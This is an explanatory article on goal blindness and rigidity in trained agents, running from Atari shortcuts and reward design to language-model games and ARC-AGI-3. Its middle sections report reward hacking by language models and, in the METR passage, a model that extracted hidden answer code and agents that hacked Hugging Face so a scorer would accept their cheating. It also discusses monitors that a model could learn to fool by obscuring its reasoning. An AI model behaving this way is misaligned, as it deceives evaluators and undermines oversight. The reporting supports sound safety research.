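All five agents have a perfect record in training, so their rewards don't distinguish them. As in CoinRun, which agent training produces depends on what the network learns most easily. A real network can depend on two correlated cues in much the same way as a weighted average depends on two heights, though it doesn't calculate that average.

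More practice against this opponent wouldn't help either, because the paddle would track the ball in every game.

### Why the highlighted pixels look right

Researchers often check what an agent relies on by making an *importance map* (also called a saliency map), which highlights the pixels that most affect the network's choice of action. They estimate each pixel's effect by, for example, covering up small parts of the picture in turn. If the map highlighted an empty corner of the screen, something would clearly be wrong.

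In Pong, the importance maps showed no such warning sign. Delfosse and colleagues report that the agent in the original game had a perfect score, acted consistently and produced maps that made intuitive sense. The *HackAtari* poster by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues also reports that importance maps did not reveal when agents had learned simpler goals than intended.

A Pong player has good reason to use every object on the screen. It has to hit the ball, and it wants to send the ball where the opponent's paddle isn't. We would therefore expect an excellent player's map to highlight both the ball and the opponent's paddle, but so would the map of an agent with $w=0.5$, whose choice depends equally on the two. The map shows that the paddle affects the action, but not whether the agent uses it to aim or to find the ball.

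Moving the opponent's paddle while leaving the ball in place can separate these two uses. If the agent's own paddle then goes to the wrong height, the agent was using the opponent to find the ball. This test requires altering the game, because the opponent's paddle and the ball are seldom far apart in ordinary play.

### Kangaroo: fighting monkeys instead of climbing

The Pong agent did what its designers wanted until the game changed, but agents trained on Kangaroo did something else even in the original game. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top of the screen to reach her child while monkeys get in her way. Punching monkeys earns points, and agents trained on the score learned to fight them instead of climbing.

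This is goal blindness with the same cause as in CoastRunners. The score is a proxy for the rescue, and the agent can keep earning points on the lower floors.

HackAtari can also remove the monkeys. This makes the climb safer, so a player trying to reach the child should do better. An agent that has only learned to fight loses its source of points and the situations it knew how to handle. Its goal blindness makes it rigid, because it never practised climbing to the child.

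*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch in code that researchers can edit. Agents found the same shortcuts in the rebuilt Kangaroo and Bank Heist as in the originals, so a quirk of the old emulator is an unlikely cause. The games' rules are a more likely one, since the rebuilt versions copy them.

With the new code, researchers can also test two explanations for the agent's failure to climb. They can deduct points for punching and train the agent again. If it then learns to climb, the points for fighting were keeping it from climbing. If it just stops fighting and stands still, it probably never discovered that climbing is rewarded, which is a problem of exploration. Another change swaps the positions of the ladders, which HackAtari couldn't do because the original game doesn't store those positions in the part of memory that HackAtari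 edits. If an agent climbs well until the ladders move, it has memorised a route.

### Objections to the comparison with people

People who play Pong for a study already know how balls bounce, and may well have played Pong before. A large language model that tries a new game also brings knowledge from its earlier training. But an Atari agent starts with random weights and has to learn everything from the screen and the score. Comparing it with people is therefore not a fair test of two ways of learning, and the title of the 2025 paper claims more than that comparison could prove. The objection doesn't affect the finding that the agent could catch the ball before the opponent froze and couldn't afterwards, because that compares the agent only with itself.

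A more serious objection is that a game can be simpler for a person and still unfamiliar to a network. When the opponent freezes in the middle, the agent gets screens with the ball at the top and the opponent's paddle halfway down, which it rarely or never got in training. It might fail because these screens are new, not because it was using the paddle to find the ball. Gamrian and Goldberg's results make this plausible. Adding a rectangle to the background of Breakout reduced the agent's score to 3, even though the agent can't have been relying on a rectangle that wasn't there in training.

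The two explanations predict different mistakes. In the invented example, an agent that gives equal weight to the ball and the opponent ends up halfway between them. If the ball arrives at 0, the agent goes to 20 when the opponent is frozen at 40, and to −20 when the opponent is frozen at −40. An agent that is merely thrown off by the new picture has no reason to miss toward the opponent. A lower score is consistent with either explanation, so the number of games in which IMPALA's score dropped isn't necessarily the number in which it had learned a shortcut.

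Both explanations count as rigidity, but they need different fixes. Training the network to ignore irrelevant visual details might help in Breakout, but the opponent's paddle in Pong matters to the game, and the agent needs to learn what it does.

Training on a single fixed game also invites overfitting. The standard method is to train an agent on one version of a game, test it on the same version and publish the score, so training never rewards an agent for handling any other version. *JAXtari*, for example, did not try to make agents interchangeable between the original games and their copies, because tiny differences in timing or random numbers are enough to prevent a trained agent from transferring from one to the other.

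On this view, the fault lies with the training set, not with reinforcement learning itself. That seems right but incomplete, because training can include many different situations and still allow a shortcut. CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels still ran past the coin when it was moved, because it had been in the same place in every training level. To prevent the shortcut in Pong, training has to include games in which the paddle doesn't follow the ball.

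### Giving the agent objects instead of pixels

Since changes in the picture easily disrupt networks, it might help to leave the picture out. An *object-based* agent receives a list of the objects on the screen, with the type, position and speed of each. A rectangle in the background can't affect the agent unless the list includes it.

Giving an agent object positions instead of pixels does not by itself guarantee better performance. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of agent on 13 Atari games, with five runs each. They scaled the scores so that human performance equals 1, then averaged the middle half of the results. An agent that received pixels scored 0.69, while one that received exact object positions and processed them with a transformer (the kind of network used in language models) scored 0.54.

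Derstroff and colleagues think the problem is that these positions are relative to a corner of the screen. In Asterix, a game in which the player collects objects on several rows, a cauldron five squares to the right calls for the same move on every row. But an agent at (1, 0) with the cauldron at (1, 5) receives different numbers from an agent at (3, 4) with the cauldron at (3, 9), so it has to learn the same response again for each row. Their solution is to subtract the position of an *anchor*, usually the player's own figure, from the position of every object. In both cases the cauldron is then at (0, 5). If everything on the screen shifts by some amount $c$, the numbers don't change at all, because

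$$(p_{\text{object}} + c) - (p_{\text{anchor}} + c) = p_{\text{object}} - p_{\text{anchor}}$$

With relative positions, the same transformer scored 1.10, about the human level. A simpler network also improved, from 0.62 to 0.77.

The agents then played modified games from HackAtari without further training. Derstroff and colleagues measured how much performance they kept with the ratio

$$\varrho = \frac{r_{\text{variant}} - r_{\min}}{r_{\text{original}} - r_{\min}}$$

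where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest possible score. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so an agent that goes from 21 to −7 keeps 14 of 42 points, or a third. The transformer with relative positions lost 4 percent of its performance, compared with 30 percent for the same transformer with absolute positions. Since the absolute version also received exact positions, unfamiliar pictures can't account for its loss, although unfamiliar combinations of positions still could.

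This is the best result so far on these modified games, but the programs read the positions directly from the game's memory, so the agents never had to recognise anything. A system that found the objects with a camera would make mistakes. The designer also has to choose an anchor that matters for the agent's decisions. Derstroff and colleagues used the ball in a simulated table football game where the agent controls eleven figures. In a chasing game they built to test the method, the gains depended on choosing a suitable anchor.

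Relative positions don't remove the shortcut in Pong either. If the agent's own paddle is the anchor, the ball and the opponent's paddle are still at nearly the same height throughout training, and an agent can use either to decide where to move. The method does guarantee that shifting the whole scene won't affect the agent, because relative positions stay the same. An average loss of only 4 percent suggests that its agents avoided many other problems too, but as with IMPALA, an average can hide a collapse in one game.

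*HackAtari* proposes another way to use objects, through neurosymbolic agents that combine neural networks with explicit rules and learn separate skills that a designer can combine or adjust. A designer could read a rule such as "move to the height of the opponent's paddle" and replace the paddle with the ball, whereas in an ordinary network the same rule is spread over many weights. This helps only if the rules are short enough to read and the designer notices that one is wrong.

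### Training on more than one version

The other approach is to change the training, and Rusu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that variety would help. They had a separate expert for each version of a game and tested every expert on every other version. For versions with several changes, the agent trained on the basic game was often not the best choice. In all three games, picking at random among the three experts that did best on a version gave a median of more than 40 percent of the score of an agent trained on that version. This was better than using the basic game's expert. This shows that knowledge from several versions is useful, but finding the best three required testing all the experts first. It also doesn't show what a single agent would learn from training on all the versions together.

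Until recently, such training was slow. *JAXtari* runs thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor, and an agent can complete 100 million steps in under an hour from pixels, or in under 17 minutes from object positions. But the robustness experiments in *JAXtari* still trained agents only on the unmodified games. Across 15 games, a standard PPO agent's performance mostly fell and rarely rose when the researchers modified the game, which shows that faster training on the original game does not solve the problem. The modifications were more varied than HackAtari's simplifications, so some of the drops may reflect harder games.

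Adding a few games with a frozen opponent may not be enough either, just as a few mazes with the cheese away from the corner may not be enough for the mouse. In the invented Pong example, if the opponent is frozen in 2 percent of training games, an agent that uses only the opponent's paddle misses 1.8 percent of all balls, which may be too small a loss for training to correct.

To add frozen opponents to training, though, a designer has to suspect that the agent is relying on the opponent's paddle. Trying many modifications on a trained agent is a good way to find such shortcuts, and fast simulators make it practical to do this and then retrain. But once a modification is part of training, a good score on it no longer shows that the agent can cope with change. The designer needs to save some modifications for the final test, preferably ones that disrupt different cues than the training modifications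 do.

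## Language-model agents that pursue the score

Unlike the Atari agents, a large language model has been trained on a vast amount of text before it plays a game, so it may be able to identify a racetrack and infer that a boat should go round it. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether this training helps by having language models play text versions of DeepMind's safety gridworlds, including Boat Race, where stepping on and off one arrow earns as many points as sailing laps.

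The models received the grid as text characters. The prompt told each model that it was the letter A and could move up, down, left or right, and listed its last four observations and moves. It didn't mention the aim of the game or the rewards. Each model played 100 games of 50 moves. Under the rules in DeepMind's code, 50 clockwise moves score 50 on the hidden performance measure and earn 25 points of observed reward.

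| Boat Race, 50 moves | Hidden performance | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps | 50 | 25 |
| Stepping on and off one arrow throughout | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 48.42 | 24.07 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.66 | 9.43 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −9.06 | −19.94 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 21.96 | 6.82 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −14.00 | −18.98 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before each move, sailed almost perfect laps, but GPT-5-mini did not. In one game, GPT-5-mini began stepping on and off a single tile after move 36 and kept doing so after writing that it had been oscillating.

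The scores don't fit well with Çağatan and Zhao's description of this as reward hacking. GPT-5-mini's observed reward was less than half that of the model that sailed laps, and lower than its own hidden score. An agent that had exploited the arrow from the start would have earned 25 points and scored 0 on the hidden measure. The prompts printed in the paper also contain no rewards, so an untrained model had no score to pursue. GPT-5-mini may instead have lost track of where it was going.

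Other games in the suite did produce the expected gap. In Tomato Watering, where a bucket makes every tomato appear watered, GPT-5-mini earned 13.26 points of observed reward but only 3.41 on the hidden measure. But good hidden scores could be accidental. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did very well in a game that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it.

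Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score by 31 points, so not knowing the task caused much of its failure. Çağatan and Zhao emphasise that it still did worse than the Thinking model, which received no such instruction. The remaining gap could be due to skill. In another gridworld, GPT-5-mini miscounted its position and walked into lava while trying to avoid it. The researchers told only one model the goal, and none of the four models they tested was among the strongest of 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, sailed clockwise without feedback in Gallego's version of the game.

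### What training on the score did

The results after training are better evidence of goal blindness. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. They used GRPO, which has the model attempt the same game several times, here four, and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. After training in Boat Race, the 7B and 14B models stepped on and off one arrow, which earned them about 22 points of observed reward, close to the maximum of 25, but about 0 on the hidden measure.

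Before training, the agents' hidden scores were about −23 and −29 because they mostly moved the wrong way. Training taught them to collect points, which happened to stop them from going backwards, so it had not made them worse at racing.

Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence. A model that can read the grid finds the nearest reward immediately, so all its attempts look alike and none of them is a lap. GRPO then has nothing better to reinforce. The researchers tried several remedies:

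- Larger models fell into the same loop.
- GiGPO, an algorithm that also compares individual moves made from the same state, changed nothing in the two games where they tested it.
- A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the failure in a game called Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. A history of ten moves instead of two didn't help there either.
- A bonus for varied output had almost no effect when it was small and made the models incoherent when it was large.

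This diagnosis has a problem in Boat Race. Even if one of the four attempts sailed perfect laps while the others used the loop, all four would earn 25 points, so none would be above average and GRPO wouldn't reinforce the lap. Comparing individual moves wouldn't help, because the rewards also match move for move. DeepMind's original agents, which started with random weights, had ended up in the same loop, so competence isn't necessary for the failure.

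Exploration couldn't have solved Absent Supervisor either. The agent loses points for taking a short cut only when a supervisor is present. Without the supervisor, the short cut earns more than the safe path, so an agent that tried both would still choose it. The reward is wrong in both games, and the remedies were ways of finding more of it.

The diagnosis fits Island Navigation much better. There the observed reward is correct, but the smaller models walked into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. This ends the game, and since every step loses a point, drowning early scores better than wandering. If three attempts end in the water with −2 points each and a fourth wanders for 50 steps and gets −50, the average is −14. Drowning scores above that average, so GRPO reinforces it. If the fourth attempt instead reached the goal and earned 45, the average would be 9.75, and GRPO would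 reinforce reaching the goal. One of the three 14B runs found the goal and scored about 45.

### Rewarding each step of an answer

Developers of language models, like game designers, have to choose between sparse and dense rewards. A model solves a maths problem in many steps of reasoning, but the simplest reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't identify the step that went wrong. Some developers therefore use a *process reward model*, a second network that judges every step. Its rewards are subgoal rewards, like those for subroutines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that if the process reward model rewards plausible-looking steps instead of valid ones, the language model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

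Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that a model trained to maximize the sum of its step rewards learned to write only preliminary thinking and never solve the problem. In one answer from their training, three steps of thinking earned 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99 points. The six steps of the solution contained mistakes and lost 0.17 points in total. The whole answer earned 2.54 points, but stopping before the solution would have earned 2.71.

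Their remedy was to value an answer by its worst step instead of the sum of its steps' rewards. Models trained this way did about as well as models rewarded only for correct final answers, and needed about 30 percent as many training steps. Summing the rewards made training collapse early.

An invented example shows what the choice of formula can and can't do. Suppose a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1. One answer solves the problem in five steps, of which four score 0.9 and a difficult one scores 0.6. A second answer stops after two planning steps that score 0.9 each. A third gives the same two steps, then restates the plan ten times, and each restatement also scores 0.9. The table includes the logarithm of the score, a formula given in the textbook.

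| How training combines the step scores | Solved problem | Plan only | Padded plan | Best if a correct final answer earns 1 more point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.2 | 1.8 | 10.8 | Padded plan |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.93 | −0.21 | −1.26 | Solved problem |
| Minimum | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Solved problem |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Solved problem |

No formula that uses only the step scores favours solving the problem. Adding up the scores rewards padding, while adding up their logarithms rewards stopping early, because each logarithm here is negative and so lowers the total. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites several studies in which trained models added many correct but unnecessary steps or used very few steps, without getting more answers right.

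Rewarding correct final answers fixes the problems in three of the four rows. Cheng and colleagues got their best model by combining the minimum with a 10 percent share of such rewards. It averaged 53.3 percent on five maths benchmarks. But in some runs, the program that checked answers wrongly accepted long, repetitive ones, and training collapsed within five updates.

A model can also raise its process reward, the reward for its steps, by repeating itself. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to write critiques of other models' answers. When it was rewarded for covering the points that human critics had made, it wrote far too many critiques. The researchers then used a measure that also penalised irrelevant points. Late in training, the model began repeating identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its reward for the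 final judgement fell. In response, the researchers told the grader to check for repetition first.

A designer can also limit how much the steps are worth. One reward tested in *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) gives up to 0.4 points for the share of steps that a judge marks correct, and 0.6 if the judge accepts the whole solution. A rejected solution with two correct steps out of four earns 0.2. Adding six trivial correct steps would raise that to 0.32, but no amount of padding can raise it to the 0.6 given for an accepted solution.

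The judge checked each step of their best model's solutions, but the reward depended only on the judge's final verdict. This model averaged 47.4 percent on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent for one rewarded for matching the known answers. Checking the steps can therefore be useful even without a separate reward for each one.

### Rewarding tool calls

Many language-model agents can also call tools such as search engines and calculators. A developer who wants an agent to check facts may reward it for doing so. *OpenReward* (2025) compares ways of setting this reward for a model that uses tools to judge long answers. The model searched too little and made worse judgements when it received no reward for tool use, but it hacked the reward when it received a separate one for choosing the right tools.

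The size of that reward helps explain why. A correct judgement was worth 1 point, and tool choice added or subtracted up to 0.5. A wrong judgement with the right tools could therefore earn 0.5, as much as a correct judgement with the wrong tools. The main version of the method counts the tool reward only when the judgement is correct, so calling tools can't make up for a wrong judgement.

*S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific questions about images, had the opposite problem. Its first reward gave a perfect tool score for making no calls, and the model stopped using tools. A revised reward gave the full score for one call, nothing for no calls, and less for further calls, which stopped the collapse. But the new reward may encourage unnecessary calls, because it favours making one even when the question doesn't need it.

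Other researchers try to limit unnecessary calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) rewards a model for making the calls in a reference solution. That reward alone encourages the model to make as many calls as possible, since extra calls might match more of the reference, so the method deducts points for calls beyond a limit. If the reference solution has four calls, the model can make six before it starts losing points.

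*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) instead has another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and deducts 0.5 points for every unnecessary one. A correct final answer earns 1 point, so two unnecessary calls cancel it out, and an agent that makes three scores lower than if it had answered wrongly without using any tools. If the judge often mistakes useful calls for unnecessary ones, the penalty could teach the agent to avoid tools it needs.

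Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied agents that search for information and earn reward for correctly formatted tool calls and correct final answers. The agents often relied on a narrow set of tools, and their reasoning didn't always depend on what the tools returned. Counting calls therefore doesn't show whether an agent used the results. Checking the final answer doesn't either, because the agent may already have known it. A more direct test is to change the returned text in a way that should affect the answer, and check whether the answer changes.

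To make agents use the evidence, Ma and colleagues require them to state after each search whether the results were helpful and, if so, to cite them. They reward citations that are valid and consistent with that statement. An agent can earn this reward by calling every result unhelpful and citing nothing, so they add a reward based on how the agent's judgement changes when the evidence changes, and another for final answers that agree with the evidence. They report that the combination reduced the problem, though they studied only tools that retrieve information.

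Pointless tool calls have also appeared in a commercial model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours found in an earlier model, GPT-5.1 Thinking. The card gives no cause. Given the experiments with *OpenReward*, a reward for using tools is one of several plausible explanations.

### How much can the model do without cheating?

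Score-seeking can make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

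METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

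| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails the other three. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 40 percent if the cheating attempts are discarded. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, so these tasks are within the model's horizon only if cheating counts as success.

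Each way of handling cheating attempts also has a weakness. Counting an attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found an easier way. Counting it as a success credits the model for finding a hidden answer rather than for the skill METR wanted to measure. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

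METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It thinks GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models, based partly on OpenAI's results from other benchmarks. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR writes that it didn't change its conclusions in response.

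Unlike the boat in the lagoon, these models have more than a score to go by. In 2025 METR found that models that cheated on its tasks showed awareness that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it. Such a model can describe the main objective correctly and still pursue the score, so it isn't blind to the objective in the usual sense.

The same priority appeared outside a test environment in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were largely trying to get their evaluation's scorer to accept their cheating, according to the investigation by METR and Redwood Research summarised in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

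### Does training on rewards produce cheating?

METR's results don't show how GPT-5.6 Sol acquired this tendency, because METR tested a finished model. One way to find out is to compare closely related models that received different amounts of reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) makes this comparison for agents that use tools over several steps, and also tests whether making the environment harder to exploit helps.

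Another way is to train a model in an environment that rewards cheating and see if it learns to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports an attempt with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, some as simple as adding a particular comment to the code. The Qwen 3 models trained on these problems, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learned to exploit the checks very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. Some of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution that were wrong but passed a weak check.

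This seems to contradict Çağatan and Zhao, who describe reward hacking as a structural consequence of training capable models on proxy rewards. The difference may lie in what the model has to discover. In Boat Race, the loop takes two moves and lies next to the starting square. In a coding problem, the model has to notice a weakness in the checking program while trying to write a solution, and an honest solution also earns the reward. If the model rarely tries an exploit, training has few chances to reinforce it.

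The choice of model also mattered. EleutherAI next trained models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, both Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B found about 35 percent of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 percent of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5 percent.

Developers who can't remove every loophole can monitor for cheating during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a language model as a judge to score each response from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking. Such a judge could catch exploits that nobody had anticipated. But if the developer subtracts the judge's score from the reward, the model can increase its reward by fooling the judge as well as by behaving honestly. Ma and colleagues note that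 a model may learn to obscure its intermediate reasoning if that reasoning is monitored.

METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because such training would pressure the model to hide its intentions. METR was also somewhat reassured that the cheating was easy to notice. If a later model showed much less cheating, METR could become more concerned, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR writes that testing a finished model can't rule this out and that an outside evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check.

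## Unfamiliar games: what large pretrained models change

The Atari agents that failed after small changes all learned by reinforcement learning, but they also started from random weights and practised a single game. Either the reinforcement learning or these other conditions could explain their rigidity. Large language models help to separate the two explanations because they also undergo reinforcement learning, but only after learning from text, and they aren't built for one game. If such a model can pick up a game it has never encountered, reinforcement learning alone can't explain why agents are rigid.

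### The case that AI can't learn a new game

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues argued in 2026 that no current system learns a new game as a person does. *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, from the university's Tandon engineering school, summarises their objections to each method. Reinforcement learning produces agents that are expert in the exact situations they practised, and moving or recolouring a few things on the screen can ruin their play, as HackAtari's changes did. Programs that plan ahead, like those for chess and Go, are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models are trained on text that contains few sequences of game screens and moves. When one plays a well-known game successfully, it often relies on software written for that game to interpret the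 screen, manage the model's memory and carry out its moves.

They also object to how slowly machines learn. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, an agent driven by curiosity may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even entirely new mechanics in under 10 hours. The comparison is loose, because working out the mechanics is different from finishing the game.

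Togelius and colleagues propose a test in which a model would have to play and win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in about the time a person needs. They write that the field is "nowhere near solving" this, and that when a language model plays an unfamiliar game, "the result is almost certain failure".

*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which Togelius co-wrote, presents a benchmark for testing language models on arcade-style games. The games are written in a special description language that lets researchers produce new games and levels quickly, which makes it harder for models to overfit. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, an interview about updating an older game benchmark for language models, Togelius said that all the models had failed.

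### ARC-AGI-3: no instructions and no stated goal

The ARC Prize Foundation released a larger test of the same ability in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts.

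The games come with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do and what completes a level. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. In the earlier cases, an agent received a reward and sometimes learned the wrong goal from it. Here the player must guess the goal from the scene, and the only confirmation is that the next level starts.

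Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. To rule out lucky wins, the designers required every level after the first to remain unbeaten through a million random moves. They also considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both with at most half the code of two separate programs.

Ten members of the public tried each game. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it, so its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games does not mean that a typical person can solve them all.

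### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a player uses. The human baseline for a level, $h_l$, is the upper median among the people who completed it (the third fastest of four or five, for example). A player who completes level $l$ in $a_l$ actions scores

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns a quarter of the credit. (The text of *ARC-AGI-3* caps a level at 115 percent, but this formula squares the cap and allows 132.) Later levels count for more. If a game has $n$ levels and the player completes the first $k$, the score for the game is

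$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops a player from making up for unfinished levels by being unusually fast on the others. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions.

| Levels completed | Actions per level | Score for the game |
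|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 | 100% |
| First three | 10 | 40% |
| All five | 20 | 25% |
| First only | 10 | 6.7% |
| All five | 50 | 4% |

A player who finishes the whole game slowly can score less than one who gets stuck on level 4. Fifty actions is also the limit, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number.

A perfect score is well above ordinary human performance, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI also notes that models don't know how they will be scored and can't see their score while playing. This makes it harder for them to pursue the score itself, as some language models do on coding tasks.

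### From 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months

ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games, which it doesn't publish but has to send to the companies that run the models.

| Model | Score reported | Semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.16% |
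| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from a revision in April. At the release, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a best score of 0.37 percent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A model can make a little progress and still score this low. If every game had five levels, a model that completed the first level of four games at human pace, and nothing else, would score about 0.5 percent.

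ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning. ARC Prize tested Opus 5 on these games at only one reasoning-effort setting, so the model might have scored higher with more effort.

### Wrong analogies and lucky levels

In May, when the best scores were still below 1 percent, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by the two models to find out what was going wrong. The team wrote a winning strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in its official runs, so the analysis of that model relies on separate runs in which it was asked for more explanation.

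Most often, a model identified what an action did but not how it served the goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. But it never inferred that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy a target picture, and it scored 0.

The models also mistook new games for old ones. Their reasoning mentioned Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and CoinRun. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout, and again scored 0. According to ARC Prize, the model built a theory of the whole game from a slight visual resemblance, then wasted its actions testing that theory's predictions. The Breakout agent that failed with a rectangle in the background had almost the reverse problem, because a game it knew looked unfamiliar.

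Completing a level didn't always help with the next one. In another game, Opus 4.7 beat level 1 in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. Level 2 required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. Like the CoinRun agent, Opus had a wrong idea that worked until the situation changed.

But Opus 4.7 could have changed its theory during the game. The CoinRun agent's policy was fixed by the time the coin moved, while a language model can read the record of its failed moves and try another theory. Opus tended to stick to a wrong theory, which fits the term "rigidity". GPT-5.5 had the opposite weakness, which the term hardly describes. It often came up with the right idea, but kept considering others and never turned it into a plan.

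ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 completed early levels and then committed to a wrong subgoal. This resembles goal blindness, except that nobody had rewarded the subgoal, and the model had instead misjudged what would complete the level.

### What the harness remembers

Some of these failures may have been caused by the *harness*, the program a language model needs in order to play a game. The harness sends the model the screen, passes its chosen action to the game, and determines what it reads on the next turn. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) lists what a harness controls, including the model's memory, its tools and how often the model is called, and notes that the benchmark doesn't specify these choices.

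ARC Prize's official harness is deliberately minimal. When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, it found that this harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 screens, even at one character per cell.

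OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, *compaction*, summarises old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it produced about a sixth as much text. It completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level.

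OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it normally leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with and without such settings and found an even larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for the semi-private games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

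| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
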